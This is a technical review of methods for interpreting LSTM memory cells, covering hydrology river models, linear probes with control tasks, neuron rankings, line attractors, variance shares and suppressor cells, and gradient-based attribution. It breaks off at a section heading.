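Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* that there is no reason for an LSTM river model to keep a process in one cell, and that it could model the process as the difference between two cells. They also expect dropout to encourage copies of a signal across cells. If training zeroes each hidden value with a probability of 0.4, a readout that relies on one cell loses the signal 40% of the time, while a readout with three copies loses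 all of them only 6.4% of the time.

The correlations among the top cells help show whether those cells hold the same part of the target or different parts. Suppose two cells each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation of only 0.61 with the target, so the second cell adds almost nothing. If they are uncorrelated, the best sum has a correlation of 0.85, because each cell holds a different part of the target.

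### Snow and soil water in two small networks

Kratzert and colleagues compared every cell of their two 10-cell river networks with three stores of water in the simulation model: the snowpack, an upper soil store that feeds quick runoff, and a lower store of groundwater that keeps the river flowing in dry spells.

In both basins, several cells correlated strongly with both soil stores, and in the snowy basin some cells also correlated strongly with the snowpack. Most of the displayed correlations were positive, and the negative ones were weaker. Kratzert and colleagues took the number of matching cells as a sign that the networks were larger than necessary. Their plot can't show whether a signal was spread over several weakly correlated cells, because they displayed only correlations stronger than 0.5.

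Kratzert and colleagues were puzzled that the cells matched the groundwater store much better in the basin without snow, although groundwater supplies a smaller share of the river there (44%, against 66% in the snowy basin). Perhaps the network for the snowy basin spread the groundwater signal over more cells, but single-cell correlations can't test this. They call the correlation analysis "difficult to interpret in detail".

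They used a method called integrated gradients to find out which weather inputs drove cell 4 in the snowy basin, the cell with the highest correlation with the snowpack. The gradient alone, meaning how much the cell's value changes when one input changes slightly, is simpler to use but can be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. For example, if a value is $\tanh(x)$ and $x$ is 4, a small change in $x$ has almost no effect, although raising $x$ from 0 to 4 increased the value from 0 to 0.999.

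Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$ \text{attribution}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')} . $$

Here $F$ is the value of cell 4 on the last day, and $x$ contains 365 days of five weather variables, or 1,825 numbers. Kratzert and colleagues used 1,000 steps along the path and a baseline of zeros. Since they had normalised the inputs, that baseline represents a year in which every day has average weather. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the cell's value for the actual weather and its value for the baseline.

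Precipitation had the largest positive influence on the cell, and solar radiation had a negative one. All the influences appeared only when temperatures were around or below freezing. The cell state began to build up as temperatures fell in October 1999 and declined when they rose again. This is good evidence that the cell doesn't simply add up all precipitation, since it would then also respond to summer rain. However, Kratzert and colleagues showed only one 365-day sample, and the attributions show what drives the cell but not whether the predicted flow depends on it.

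Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) found a weaker match in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*. They trained an LSTM with 28 hidden features to predict river flow, using 200 years of weather and flow from SWAT, a simulation model of river basins. They looked for the features that correlated best with the simulated soil water and snowpack, and plotted feature 24 against soil water and feature 4 against snow for one year.

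They concluded that the network had learned something about both stores, but that the agreement was "not very high". The snow feature declined much more gradually than the snowpack did. An inaccurate reference can't explain this, because the same simulator produced both the river flow and the snow. The network may have represented the snowpack poorly, or it may have stored it in a combination that no single feature reveals.

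Khandelwal and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that the network needed more data or a more suitable design. They also trained separate LSTMs to estimate soil water and snowpack. Giving these estimates to the flow network as extra inputs reduced its typical error on the last 80 years from 0.72 to 0.50, which suggests that the original network lacked some useful information about the stores. But the test also added two networks, which had learned from the simulator's own snow and soil values, and it did not cover combinations of features in the original network.

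### One probe for 669 catchments

A probe is a model that a researcher fits after training to predict a chosen variable from a network's internal values. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which is a regression on all the cells:

$$ \hat y_t = b + \sum_k \beta_k c_{k,t} . $$

A single cell is equivalent to a linear probe with all weights but one set to zero. An ordinary least-squares probe therefore correlates with the target at least as well as the best single cell on the data used for fitting. It can also find sums and differences of cells that ranking individual cells misses.

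Lees and colleagues trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict the river flow of 669 catchments (river basins) in Great Britain. Its inputs were daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, plus 21 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as soil type and land cover. Neither soil moisture nor snow depth was among the inputs or outputs.

They then fitted a separate linear probe for each of four soil layers and one for snow depth. The reference values came from ERA5-Land, a physical model's reconstruction of past conditions at the land surface. Each probe used the same weights and constant for every catchment because they assumed that the network represents soil water in the same way everywhere.

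Over the training period, Lees and colleagues found a median correlation between the probe's estimate and the reference of 0.85 for the top 7 centimetres of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest, which extends to 289 centimetres. Each probe had only 65 fitted numbers, and each year of data supplied more than 240,000 daily values, which left little room for overfitting, though scores on later years would be a better test.

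For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 over the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. Lees and colleagues write that the probe therefore describes 84% of the variance in snow depth, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, or 71%. Their abstract similarly describes the correlations as an $R^2$ above 0.8. The squared soil medians are 0.72, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.59, so only the second layer exceeds 0.8.

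A probe can also miss a signal that is present. When Lees and colleagues fitted the snow probe on all 669 catchments, every weight came out as zero. They had used a regression that penalises large weights, choosing the weights that minimise

$$ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2 + \alpha\rho\sum_k|\beta_k| + \frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{2}\sum_k \beta_k^2 , $$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\rho=0.15$. The first penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight evenly over cells that resemble each other.

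This formula makes all the weights zero unless some cell's covariance with the target exceeds $\alpha\rho$, or 0.15. Lees and colleagues scaled the targets to a standard deviation of 1, so a cell with a standard deviation of 0.5 needs a correlation above 0.3 to receive any weight when the others have none. Most British catchments have hardly any snow, so the cells' covariance with a snow signal is low when computed over all 669 together. One should rescale the cells to equal spread and try weaker penalties before concluding from zero weights that a signal is absent.

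In the snowy catchments, the probe gave much of its weight to a few cells. The two with the largest weights both showed a winter snow signal, and cell 48 in particular varied very little in summer. Lees and colleagues don't compare the probe's correlation with that of cell 48 alone, so their results don't show how much the other 63 cells added to the correlation.

### States from the wrong place and the wrong season

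Lees and colleagues ran two controls for the soil probes, refitting the probes each time. In the first, they paired each catchment's cell states with another catchment's soil moisture. In the second, they shifted the data by 180 days.

| Soil layer | Correct pairing | States from another catchment | 180-day shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
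| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correlations for the correct pairing differ slightly from the medians in the main results, and Lees and colleagues don't explain why.

They conclude that the matches are specific to the catchment and the time, and are unlikely to be due to chance. The scores fall in both controls, but states from the wrong catchment still explain about two thirds of the variance that the correct states explain. Soils across Great Britain tend to get wet and dry out at the same times, and some neighbouring catchments share their reference data. Much of a correlation of 0.90 therefore reflects weather and seasons that the whole country shares. To measure how well the network represents local conditions, one could subtract each day's national average from both the states and the soil moisture before fitting the probe.

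The 180-day shift is harder to interpret because shifting a smooth yearly cycle by half a year turns it upside down, and a refitted probe can undo this by reversing its weights. If the states held only a yearly cycle, the scores would hardly have fallen, so the large drops suggest that the states hold more. A shift of exactly one year would be a better test because it would keep the season the same and change only the weather.

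The reference data also limit what the scores can show. ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from weather data, and the LSTM must in effect do the same, so some of the agreement may come from both models accumulating the same rain. Lees and colleagues repeated the test with soil moisture from satellites and obtained a median correlation of 0.64. The satellite product and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so it is hard to say how much of the lower score is due to the network.

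### A high correlation with the wrong level

Lees and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single catchment, so it does not measure whether the probe got the catchment's average soil moisture right. In one catchment with drier soils than the national average, the probe reproduced the rises and falls in moisture but centred them on the national average. The correlation was high even though nearly every estimate was too wet. These errors were largest in unusually wet or dry catchments.

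*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) reports a similar split in a network whose cells must account for all the water that enters and leaves them. In a snowy watershed, its cell states correlated strongly over time with satellite-based soil moisture, but the two differed substantially in which areas were wettest. The satellite product is itself uncertain there because it relies more on a land-surface model when the ground is frozen or snow-covered.

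Lees and colleagues largely removed the errors in level by giving the probe a separate constant for each catchment, which hardly changed the correlations. The smaller errors don't show that the network represents how wet each catchment is, because the constants come from the reference data.

They then tried a probe with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and its estimates were also much closer to the right levels. They take this as evidence that the cell states contain the information in a nonlinear form. But the network receives 21 fixed attributes of every catchment, which probably leave traces in its states. A flexible probe might identify the catchment from these traces and output the level it learned for that catchment during fitting.

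### How much the probe itself has learned

Even a linear probe can fit noise. If the target is unrelated to the cells, a regression on $K$ cells and $n$ independent steps explains on average $K/(n-1)$ of the variance in the data used to fit it. With 256 cells and 600 frames, that is 43%, or a correlation of about 0.65. Slow signals make the problem worse. Testing the probe on separate sequences reveals this overfitting, but not whether the probe has memorised something that recurs in those sequences, such as the typical value of each phoneme.

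In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for memorisation. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers, and fitted probes that predict each word's part of speech from the model's internal values. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

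| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the nonlinear probe learns the random tags nearly as well as it learns parts of speech. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units helped considerably, but dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently.

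Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on either task.

For the speech network, one could give each phoneme a random value, use that value wherever the phoneme occurs, and smooth the resulting curve until it changes as slowly as the first mel-cepstral coefficient. If a probe predicts this curve about as well as it predicts the real coefficient, its success with the coefficient may only mean that the cells encode which phoneme is current. To test the nonlinear soil probe in the same way, one could give each catchment a random average level and see whether the probe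 learns those levels too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises control tasks because their random tags are not much like language. For example, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in a control task. The best way to solve a control task is purely to memorise each word's tag, so it is a questionable comparison for a task that depends on context.

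*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another experiment in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. The network's representations may make the task easy, in which case high accuracy on random tags partly reflects the network.

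A more recent alternative is to randomise the weights instead of the target. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with two controls, randomised labels and random directions (a direction is a set of weights over the units). It measures each result against the spread of the corresponding control scores, because the two controls differed more in their spread than in their averages. For memory cells, a random direction is a random weighted sum of the cells. If many random sums follow the target nearly as well as the fitted probe, the signal dominates the whole state, and the probe's particular weights mean little.

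### Ranking cells by their probe weights

Ranking cells by the size of their weights in a fitted probe can give a very different list from ranking them by correlation. If one cell holds $s+y$, where $s$ is a slow signal and $y$ is the target, and another holds only $s$, the probe recovers $y$ by subtracting the second cell from the first. Both weights have a size of 1, even though the second cell is uncorrelated with the target. The second cell has a large weight only because it helps cancel the slow signal in the first.

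Copies cause the opposite problem, in which a cell that holds the signal gets little or no weight. If ten cells hold the same signal, a probe may divide the weight among them or give it all to one, depending on the penalty. Weights also depend on each cell's scale, since a cell that varies little needs a large weight to contribute much. Multiplying each weight by the cell's standard deviation corrects for scale but doesn't solve the other two problems.

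Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested three such rankings on a multilingual version of BERT, whose layers have 768 units. They looked for units that encode grammatical properties such as gender, number and tense, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The first ranking sorted units by the weights of a linear probe. The second added units one at a time, choosing whichever most improved a probe that assumes normally distributed values. The third used no probe and sorted units by how much their averages differ between, for example, singular and plural words.

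Researchers usually check a ranking by training the same kind of probe that produced it on only the top units and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov also paired the rankings with different probes, and included random and reversed rankings. In just under half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one kind of probe did better with randomly chosen or supposedly unimportant units than the other did with its own top units, so accuracy reflected the quality of the probe more than that of the ranking.

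With small sets of units, even the linear probe was more accurate when it used the other probe's ranking instead of the one from its own weights. Its own ranking became better only as the sets grew. This matters when one wants a short list of cells. A good remedy is to fit probes on the top one, two, five and ten cells from each ranking and test them on new sequences. If a probe on one cell scores nearly as well as a probe on all 256, the signal is concentrated, whereas a score that keeps rising as cells are added suggests that the signal is spread out.

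The ranking that used no probe is the closest of the three to correlating each cell with the target. It was the best at picking units that affected the model's output when Antverg and Belinkov altered them, but not at predicting the grammatical properties. This gives some support to the simple correlation method, though the result comes from a transformer and categorical labels. It also shows that the units that best encode a property only partly overlap with the units the network uses for it.

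### A running total along a line

Sometimes a signal is most naturally described using the whole state. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other recurrent designs to judge whether a review was positive or negative. The curves of the individual units looked impossible to interpret. But across 1,000 reviews, two or three directions in state space accounted for about 90% of the variance in an LSTM's states. The states of untrained networks were spread over many more directions.

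As the LSTM read a review, its state moved along a nearly straight path. Words such as "amazing" pushed it towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. Its position along the path was therefore a running total of the evidence.

The researchers tested this by searching for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the network receives no input. They found about 500 for each network, lying roughly along a line that pointed in the same direction as the readout's weights. Such a line is called a line attractor because a nearby state settles onto it and then stays in place until the next informative word. This is how the network stores a total that can take any value.

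They then approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear system. This splits the state into combinations of units, and each combination grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per step. By the same rule of thumb as for a forget gate, a factor of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest combination lasted roughly 1,000 words or more and the next two about 100, while most of the others faded quickly. The average review was about 175 words, so only a few combinations could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

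A combination of units holds the long memory here. Cells can refresh one another through the recurrent weights, so a network may retain a signal for longer than any one cell's forget gate would suggest. Ranking single cells could still find matches, because every cell whose value changes along the line follows the running total to some extent. If movement along the line accounts for half of a cell's variance and the rest is unrelated, the cell's correlation with the total is 0.71. The top cell would then be the one with the smallest share of unrelated variance, so it would be misleading to call it the cell that stores the sentiment.

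When the whole state moves along one line, the position on that line is a better candidate for the signal than any single cell. One can find the line from the main directions of variation in the state, without choosing a target, and then correlate the position with the signal. This works less well for a signal that accounts for little of the overall variance, such as snow depth when only 33 of 669 catchments have much snow. A probe is more suitable there because it is fitted to the chosen signal, even if that signal accounts for little of the variance.

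### Retrained networks and smaller ones

A cell's number has meaning only within its own network. You can renumber an LSTM's cells, or reverse the sign of any cell and adjust the weights around it, without changing the outputs. These changes give a 10-cell network about 3.7 billion equivalent versions. Training can also produce solutions that differ in other ways.

Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026) found in *The Unreliable Narrator* that even a change of software can alter the cell states. They retrained river models with different versions of the software libraries. In one catchment with flow records, prediction accuracy barely changed (efficiency 0.88 ± 0.01), but the averages and spread of the cell states fluctuated noticeably. The states were identical when the software, random seed and training data were all held constant. They argue that researchers should establish this kind of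 stability before giving physical meanings to a network's internal values.

Nagumo and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Lees and colleagues, who report that their findings held when they retrained the network from a different random start. The two results are compatible if the individual cells change between training runs but some weighted sum of them still tracks soil moisture. Nagumo and colleagues compared summary statistics of the cell states, which would change in that case. They do not report refitting any probes in their conference abstract. Fitting a new probe to each retrained network would show whether a weighted sum of its cells still tracks soil moisture.

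Despite these problems, hydrologists continue to correlate individual states with physical quantities. *Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) reports strong correlations between the cell states of a 256-unit LSTM and the shallow and deep groundwater flowing into a river in New Mexico. The study also groups the units and looks for patterns across them, because single units may not be readable. It compares the cell states with the output of another simulation model, which the researchers calibrated separately for each of five years. With 256 units and only five yearly cycles, some of the correlations could easily be due to chance. The LSTM also received snow water as an input, so a cell that followed snow in this network might just be copying that input.

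Other hydrologists use networks with fewer cells. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) describes a network of three water-conserving units with LSTM-like gates. The state of the second unit appears mainly to represent the snowpack, and its contribution to the river coincides with the early spring melt. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) notes that earlier networks with only one or two such states, plus snow-informed units, were nearly as accurate as LSTMs trained on single basins. A 64-cell LSTM may therefore spread out its soil and snow signals because it has room to, rather than because predicting the river requires so many cells.

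## Measuring how much of the output passes through the cell

The readout's weights are part of the network, so anyone with a copy can look them up, whereas a researcher chooses a probe's weights. If the output is a weighted sum of hidden values, multiplying each cell's recorded hidden value by its readout weight gives the exact amount that cell contributes directly to the output.

### Dividing the output's variance among the cells

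The output at step $t$ is

$$ y_t = b + \sum_k v_k h_{k,t} , $$

where $h_{k,t}$ is the hidden value of cell $k$, $v_k$ is its readout weight and $b$ is a constant. The calculation uses covariance, the average product of two series' deviations from their averages. (Pearson's $r$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations.) The variance of a series is its covariance with itself, so one can write the output's variance as $\mathrm{Cov}(y,y)$ and replace the first $y$ with the sum:

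$$ \mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_k v_k h_k,\; y\Big) = \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_k, y) . $$

The constant $b$ disappears because it never varies. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ gives each cell a share of the output's variance, and the shares add up to one:

$$ S_k = \frac{v_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_k,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{v_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_y}\, r_k , \qquad \sum_k S_k = 1 . $$

Here $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the hidden value and the output, and $r_k$ is the correlation between them. Suppose a cell's hidden value has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with an output whose standard deviation is 1. The cell supplies 45% of the output's variance if its readout weight is 1, but only about 2% if the weight is 0.05, although the correlation is the same.

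Statisticians call this share Pratt's index and use it to measure what each predictor contributes to a regression. The shares of several predictors add up to their joint contribution, as *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* notes. Adding shares helps when several cells hold copies of a signal, because the total for the group doesn't depend on how the readout divides the weight among them.

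Shares can be negative. If two cells both hold a signal $s$, and their readout weights are 2 and −1, the output is $s$ and the shares are 200% and −100%. Both cells correlate perfectly with the output, but the second cell's contribution moves opposite to it. Critics of Pratt's index object to such values because they make little sense as portions of a whole. Pratt answered that no single number fully describes a predictor's role. A negative share means that the output would vary more without the cell. Here, holding the second cell at its average would double the output and quadruple its variance.

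The calculation requires the hidden values $h$ instead of the cell states $c$, and the output taken directly from the readout instead of the measured signal. It also checks the recording, because if the shares don't add up to one, the states and the output are probably misaligned, or something changes the output after the readout.

### How strong the best correlation has to be

Because the shares add up to one, at least one cell must correlate with the output to some extent. Multiplying the shares by $\sigma_y$ and adding them up gives

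$$ \sigma_y = \sum_k v_k\,\sigma_k\,r_k \;\le\; \max_k |r_k| \,\sum_k |v_k|\,\sigma_k , $$

and therefore

$$ \max_k |r_k| \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_y}{\sum_k |v_k|\,\sigma_k} . $$

The denominator is the standard deviation the output would have if all the contributions rose and fell together. The guaranteed correlation is therefore high when the contributions reinforce one another and low when they largely cancel.

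For 256 uncorrelated cells with equal weights and equal spread, the variances of the contributions add, so the output's standard deviation is 16 times (the square root of 256) that of a single contribution. The denominator is 256 times the standard deviation of a single contribution, so the bound is 1/16, or about 0.06. A weighted-sum readout therefore does not explain why Wu and King found a cell with a correlation of 0.9.

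If the cells are uncorrelated, each cell's share of the output's variance is the square of its correlation with the output, so a cell with a correlation of 0.9 supplies 81% of the variance. If the cells are correlated, the share can be far smaller. For example, if the 256 cells have equal weights and equal variance, and every pair has a correlation of 0.81, then each cell has a correlation of 0.9 with the output but supplies only 0.4% of the output's variance.

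Haefner (2015) derives a similar result in *A note on choice and detect probabilities* for neurons whose average activity decides between two choices. In a large group, a neuron's correlation with the decision depends on the square root of the average correlation within the group. Neurons outside the group have no influence on the decision, but they also correlate with it if they correlate with the neurons inside. For a continuous output, if pairs within the group correlate at 0.25 and pairs across its boundary at 0.20, neurons inside the group correlate with the output at 0.5 and neurons outside it at 0.4. It would be hard to identify the group from these correlations.

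The size of the readout weights also matters. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) write the output as the product of the size of the weight vector, the size of the state vector, and the correlation between the two. The task fixes the size of the output, so larger weights require either smaller states or a lower correlation. Schuessler and colleagues argue that a recurrent network with very small states would be unstable, so the correlation must be lower instead.

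They tested this by training simple recurrent networks on five tasks from neuroscience, starting from either small or large readout weights. The weights that started larger were still larger after training, and the networks with large weights ended up with low correlations. In a task that required producing a rotating signal, the two main directions of variation reproduced the output almost perfectly in a small-weight network ($R^2$ of 0.99) but captured almost none of it in a large-weight network (0.005), where it took eight directions to exceed 0.9.

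These results concern directions in state space, not single cells. But the bound on the best cell depends on the weights in the same way, because larger weights increase the denominator while the output's standard deviation stays the same. A network that starts training with large readout weights may therefore have no cell that resembles its output, even if it performs the task well.

### A perfect match that contributes nothing

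Suppose three cells, A, B and C, have hidden values built from two unrelated signals, $s$ and $u$, each with a variance of 1. Cell B's hidden value is $s+u$ and cell C's is $u$. The readout subtracts cell C from cell B and ignores cell A, so the output is $(s+u)-u=s$.

| Cell | Hidden value | Readout weight | Correlation with output | Share of output variance | Variance of the error if held at its average |
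|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | $s+u$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| C | $u$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cell A would rank first by correlation, but the readout never uses it. Cell B has the entire share. Cell C's correlation and share are both zero, yet if it stops varying, the output changes from $s$ to $s+u$, an error as large as the signal.

The last column comes from the weights and the recording alone. Holding a cell at its average removes $v_k(h_k-\bar h_k)$ from the output, so the error has variance $v_k^2\sigma_k^2$. Unlike the shares, these variances don't add up to the output's variance. Reporting both makes sense because a reader who saw only the shares would miss cell C.

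One can trace each correlation to its sources with a formula that Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, use for neurons:

$$ r_k = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_k,h_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_y} . $$

The term with $j=k$ comes from the cell's own weight, and the other terms come from cells it correlates with. For cell A, the $j=k$ term is 0 and the others sum to 1, so its whole correlation comes from the other cells. For cell C, the $j=k$ term is −1 and the others sum to 1, so they cancel.

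Changing the readout weights to 1, 0 and 0 would move the whole share from B to A but leave the output and all three correlations unchanged, so the correlations alone could not distinguish these two readouts. In the speech network, a cell like A might help produce one of the other 258 outputs or influence the first coefficient through other cells.

Statisticians call a variable like C a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease from blood pressure does better if it also takes the patient's age as an input and can subtract the part of the blood pressure due to ageing.

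Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor counts as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) defines an important feature as one with a statistical association with the target, which excludes C. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same subtraction as the example here, and objects that reading importance from the weights would credit both variables equally. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the disease, since nobody should conclude that age causes it. But an explanation of how a network computes its output must include a cell whose removal doubles the output's variance.

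*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) avoids the dispute by listing features related to the target separately from features that influence the model. For the three cells, the first list contains A and B, and the second contains B and C.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in monkeys that judged the direction in which they were moving. Neurons in one brain area, VIP, predicted the monkeys' choices substantially better than neurons in another, MSTd. But inactivating MSTd impaired the judgements, and inactivating VIP did not. Depending on how the neurons' random variations were correlated, the data were consistent with the brain giving VIP either too much weight or too little. To decide between these explanations, the researchers propose measuring how neurons correlate with the choices while one area is inactivated.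 In an LSTM, one can record every cell and read every weight, so this ambiguity doesn't arise for the direct contributions.

### What the shares leave out

The ranking in Wu and King's study used the cell state, but the shares use the hidden value, and the output gate can make the two very different. Suppose a cell's state equals the target at every step, but its output gate is open at a random 5% of steps and shut otherwise. If we ignore the squashing function, the hidden value correlates with the target at only 0.22. With a readout weight of 1, the cell supplies 5% of the output's variance, although it supplies the full value of the target whenever the gate is open.

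A cell's output gate may open rarely, but at the steps where its contribution matters most. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined how a network with two layers of 650 cells predicts "greets" or "greet" after a phrase such as "the boy near the cars". They identified one cell that stores a singular subject and another that stores a plural one. They describe a mechanism in which the cell holds the number through the intervening words, and its output gate opens when the network has to predict the verb. An average over all words would hide this contribution, so the shares should be calculated over the steps where the network predicts the verb.

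The shares can still be computed for a language model if the output is the difference between two words' scores, such as those for "greets" and "greet", before the network converts them to probabilities. That difference is a weighted sum over the cells, and each cell's weight is its weight for "greets" minus its weight for "greet". Lakretz and colleagues found that the two number cells have clearly separate weights for singular and plural verbs.

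They also found a cell, 1150, that influences the verb even though its readout weights do not separate singular from plural verbs. It is active from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly. Its weights into the forget gates of the two number cells are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While cell 1150 is active, the number cells therefore tend to keep their values, and new nouns have less effect on them. A calculation of direct shares would attribute almost none of the choice of verb to cell 1150.

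This kind of influence is recurrent, because it passes from one cell to others at the next step before it reaches the output. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025), a paper on a learning rule for recurrent networks, separates it from direct influence with a "readout-restricted derivative", which excludes everything that passes back into the recurrent network. The variance shares also exclude this recurrent influence.

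In simple recurrent networks, one can trace the longer routes by multiplying the weights along them. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained networks of 16 hidden units on four tasks, such as averaging groups of noisy inputs over five steps. They added up the weighted routes from each input to each output, and the resulting map had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with the ideal solution, compared with 0.03 to 0.24 for the recurrent weights alone.

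That comparison puts the recurrent weights at a disadvantage, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect their weights to match a map from inputs to outputs. The success of the routes is more informative. In another test, the useful signal arrived only at every second step, and the expected pattern appeared only in routes of matching lengths. An LSTM needs a different method, because its gates change the strength of every route from step to step.

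If the output is processed after the readout, the cells' contributions at the readout also no longer add up exactly to the final output. Wu and King's smoothing algorithm combines each predicted coefficient with its predicted rates of change across many frames, so a cell can affect the final curve through several output channels. If the algorithm uses fixed variances, its result is still a weighted sum of the predictions, so one can smooth each cell's contributions in the same way before calculating the shares. If a nonlinear layer follows the LSTM, the contributions no longer add up, and there is no equally simple fix.

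### Replacing fixed weights with gradients

When the route from cell to output is nonlinear or passes through several steps, the gradient of the output with respect to the cell's state can take the place of the readout weight. For the state of cell $k$ at step $\tau$ and the output at a later step $t$, the route through the cell's own memory contributes

$$ v_k\; o_{k,t}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 c_{k,t}\big)\prod_{j=\tau+1}^{t} f_{k,j} . $$

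The product of forget gates is the fraction of the old state that remains at step $t$. The term in brackets is the slope of the squashing function, which is close to zero when the state is large. Other routes pass through the gates and other cells. The chain rule gives a product like this for every route, and the total gradient is the sum of these products.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, used this to divide the influence of a subject on its verb. Their output was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. They used integrated gradients, as Kratzert and colleagues did for their snow cell. Their baseline was the midpoint between the network's input vectors for the singular and plural noun.

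Most of the influence ran along a single route, which included the two number cells that Lakretz and colleagues had identified. An intervening noun of the opposite number added an opposing influence along its own equivalent route, without weakening the first route. The network chose the wrong verb when the opposing influence was stronger.

Such an analysis can require a lot of computation, because a signal that passes through one of 256 cells at each of five steps has about a trillion possible routes. Lu and colleagues also used a coarser version that treats each gate or state vector as a single point on the route.

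The contributions also depend on the choice of baseline. The midpoint between "boy" and "boys" is sensible, but it does not correspond to any English word. Applied to a memory cell, the method might use the cell's average state as the baseline. Changing that cell while holding the others fixed may produce combinations of states that the network never reaches in normal use, and the gradients there may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

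Other methods divide the output by fixed rules instead of gradients. Arras and colleagues adapted one of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each stage among the values that produced it. This is difficult where a gate multiplies a signal, because there is no obvious way to divide a product between its factors. In their test on film reviews, giving everything to the signal worked best, while the three rules that gave the gate a portion performed at about chance level.

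The rule that gives gates no credit failed on another task, in which an agent collected coins that counted only after it had picked up a money bag. An LSTM predicted the final reward. It stored the fact that the agent had the bag and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The rule therefore gave the money bag no credit, but two of the rules that give gates a share of the credit detected it. The rule that gives gates no credit would probably also miss cell 1150, which acts through gates too.

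Arras and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, using LSTMs with a single memory cell that added or subtracted two numbers in a sequence. Four methods gave the right contributions for addition, but only relevance propagation that assigned no relevance to the gates and the gradient multiplied by the input did so for subtraction. Even relevance propagation gave worse results when the LSTM had more than one cell, possibly because the network then used its gates to store the numbers.

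## Changing the cell and watching the output

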